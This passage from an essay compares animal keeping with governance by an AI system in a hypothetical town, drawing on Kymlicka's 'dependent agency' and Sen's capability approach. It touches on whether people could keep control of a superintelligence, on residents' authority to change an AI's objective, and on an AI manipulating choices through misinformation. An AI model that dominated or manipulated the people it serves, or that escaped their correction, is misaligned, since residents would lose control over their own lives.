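Dogs can't vote or sit on juries. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka replies that young children and people with cognitive disabilities face similar obstacles, and that societies have found ways to include them through guardians, trustees or "dependent agency", in which people who know someone well help to interpret and express what that individual wants. In *Animal rights*, Ladwig (2015) agrees that animals' rights are a political matter but argues, based on animals' interests, that those rights should not be modelled on human citizenship.

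If Donaldson and Kymlicka are right, one of keepers' mistakes was to leave animals out of politics, so kept animals and people are more alike than they seem. But an AI that applied their model to people would study residents, work out what they wanted and represent them as fairly as it could, much like the council in Conitzer's last memoir. The model would be a poor one for people because guardians are meant for those who can't speak for themselves, and most adults can.

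The political difference therefore supports Burnham's demand for control, though it doesn't show that people could exercise that control. His first guardrail requires people to recognize when an AI is going wrong, and Conitzer and Rost give reasons to doubt that they could with a superintelligence. For the town's designers, the political difference means that even a very good objective would not be enough if residents had no authority to change it.

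### Was the comparison necessary?

A critic might accept all this but say that the comparison with animals wasn't needed to reach the conclusion. Amartya Sen has argued since 1979 that providing people with goods is not enough. Someone who can't walk may need more money to get around. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Sen's *capability approach* therefore judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be.

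*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) applies this approach to AI and includes domination in its analysis. One example it gives is misinformation in political campaigns, where one actor influences other people's choices to serve its own ends. On this account, the influence is wrong mainly because it is illegitimate, regardless of who benefits.

The critic is right about the conclusion, because Sen's reasons for thinking a well-fed person can have a bad life don't depend on any fact about hens. Human history is also better evidence than farming about liberty, domination and self-government, because former slaves and colonial subjects could explain what had been done to them.

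The animal case is more useful to someone who has to design a measure. Researchers who use Sen's approach can usually ask people about their lives, but animal welfare scientists had to find ways to judge a life from outside, such as demand tests and painkiller experiments. Similar methods could help with infants, people with dementia, and residents who are afraid to complain. If the town's designers didn't trust what residents said about friendship, they could measure how far residents would walk to spend an evening with a friend, a human version of the mink's weighted doors. Like the mink test, this would show how much residents wanted the evening, but not how much good it did them.

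Animal keeping also has a long record of particular standards failing, from weight gain in the 1960s to the Welfare Quality protocol's scores for drinkers. Sen explains why a measure of provision is incomplete, but his argument doesn't predict failures like these.

Economists have studied similar problems with targets in schools and hospitals. But a school controls only part of a child's day, and most patients go home. Farmers control what animals eat, where they live, which other animals they meet and whether they breed, usually for the animals' whole lives. Few human institutions have had that much control for so long, and the town's system would have nearly all of that control.
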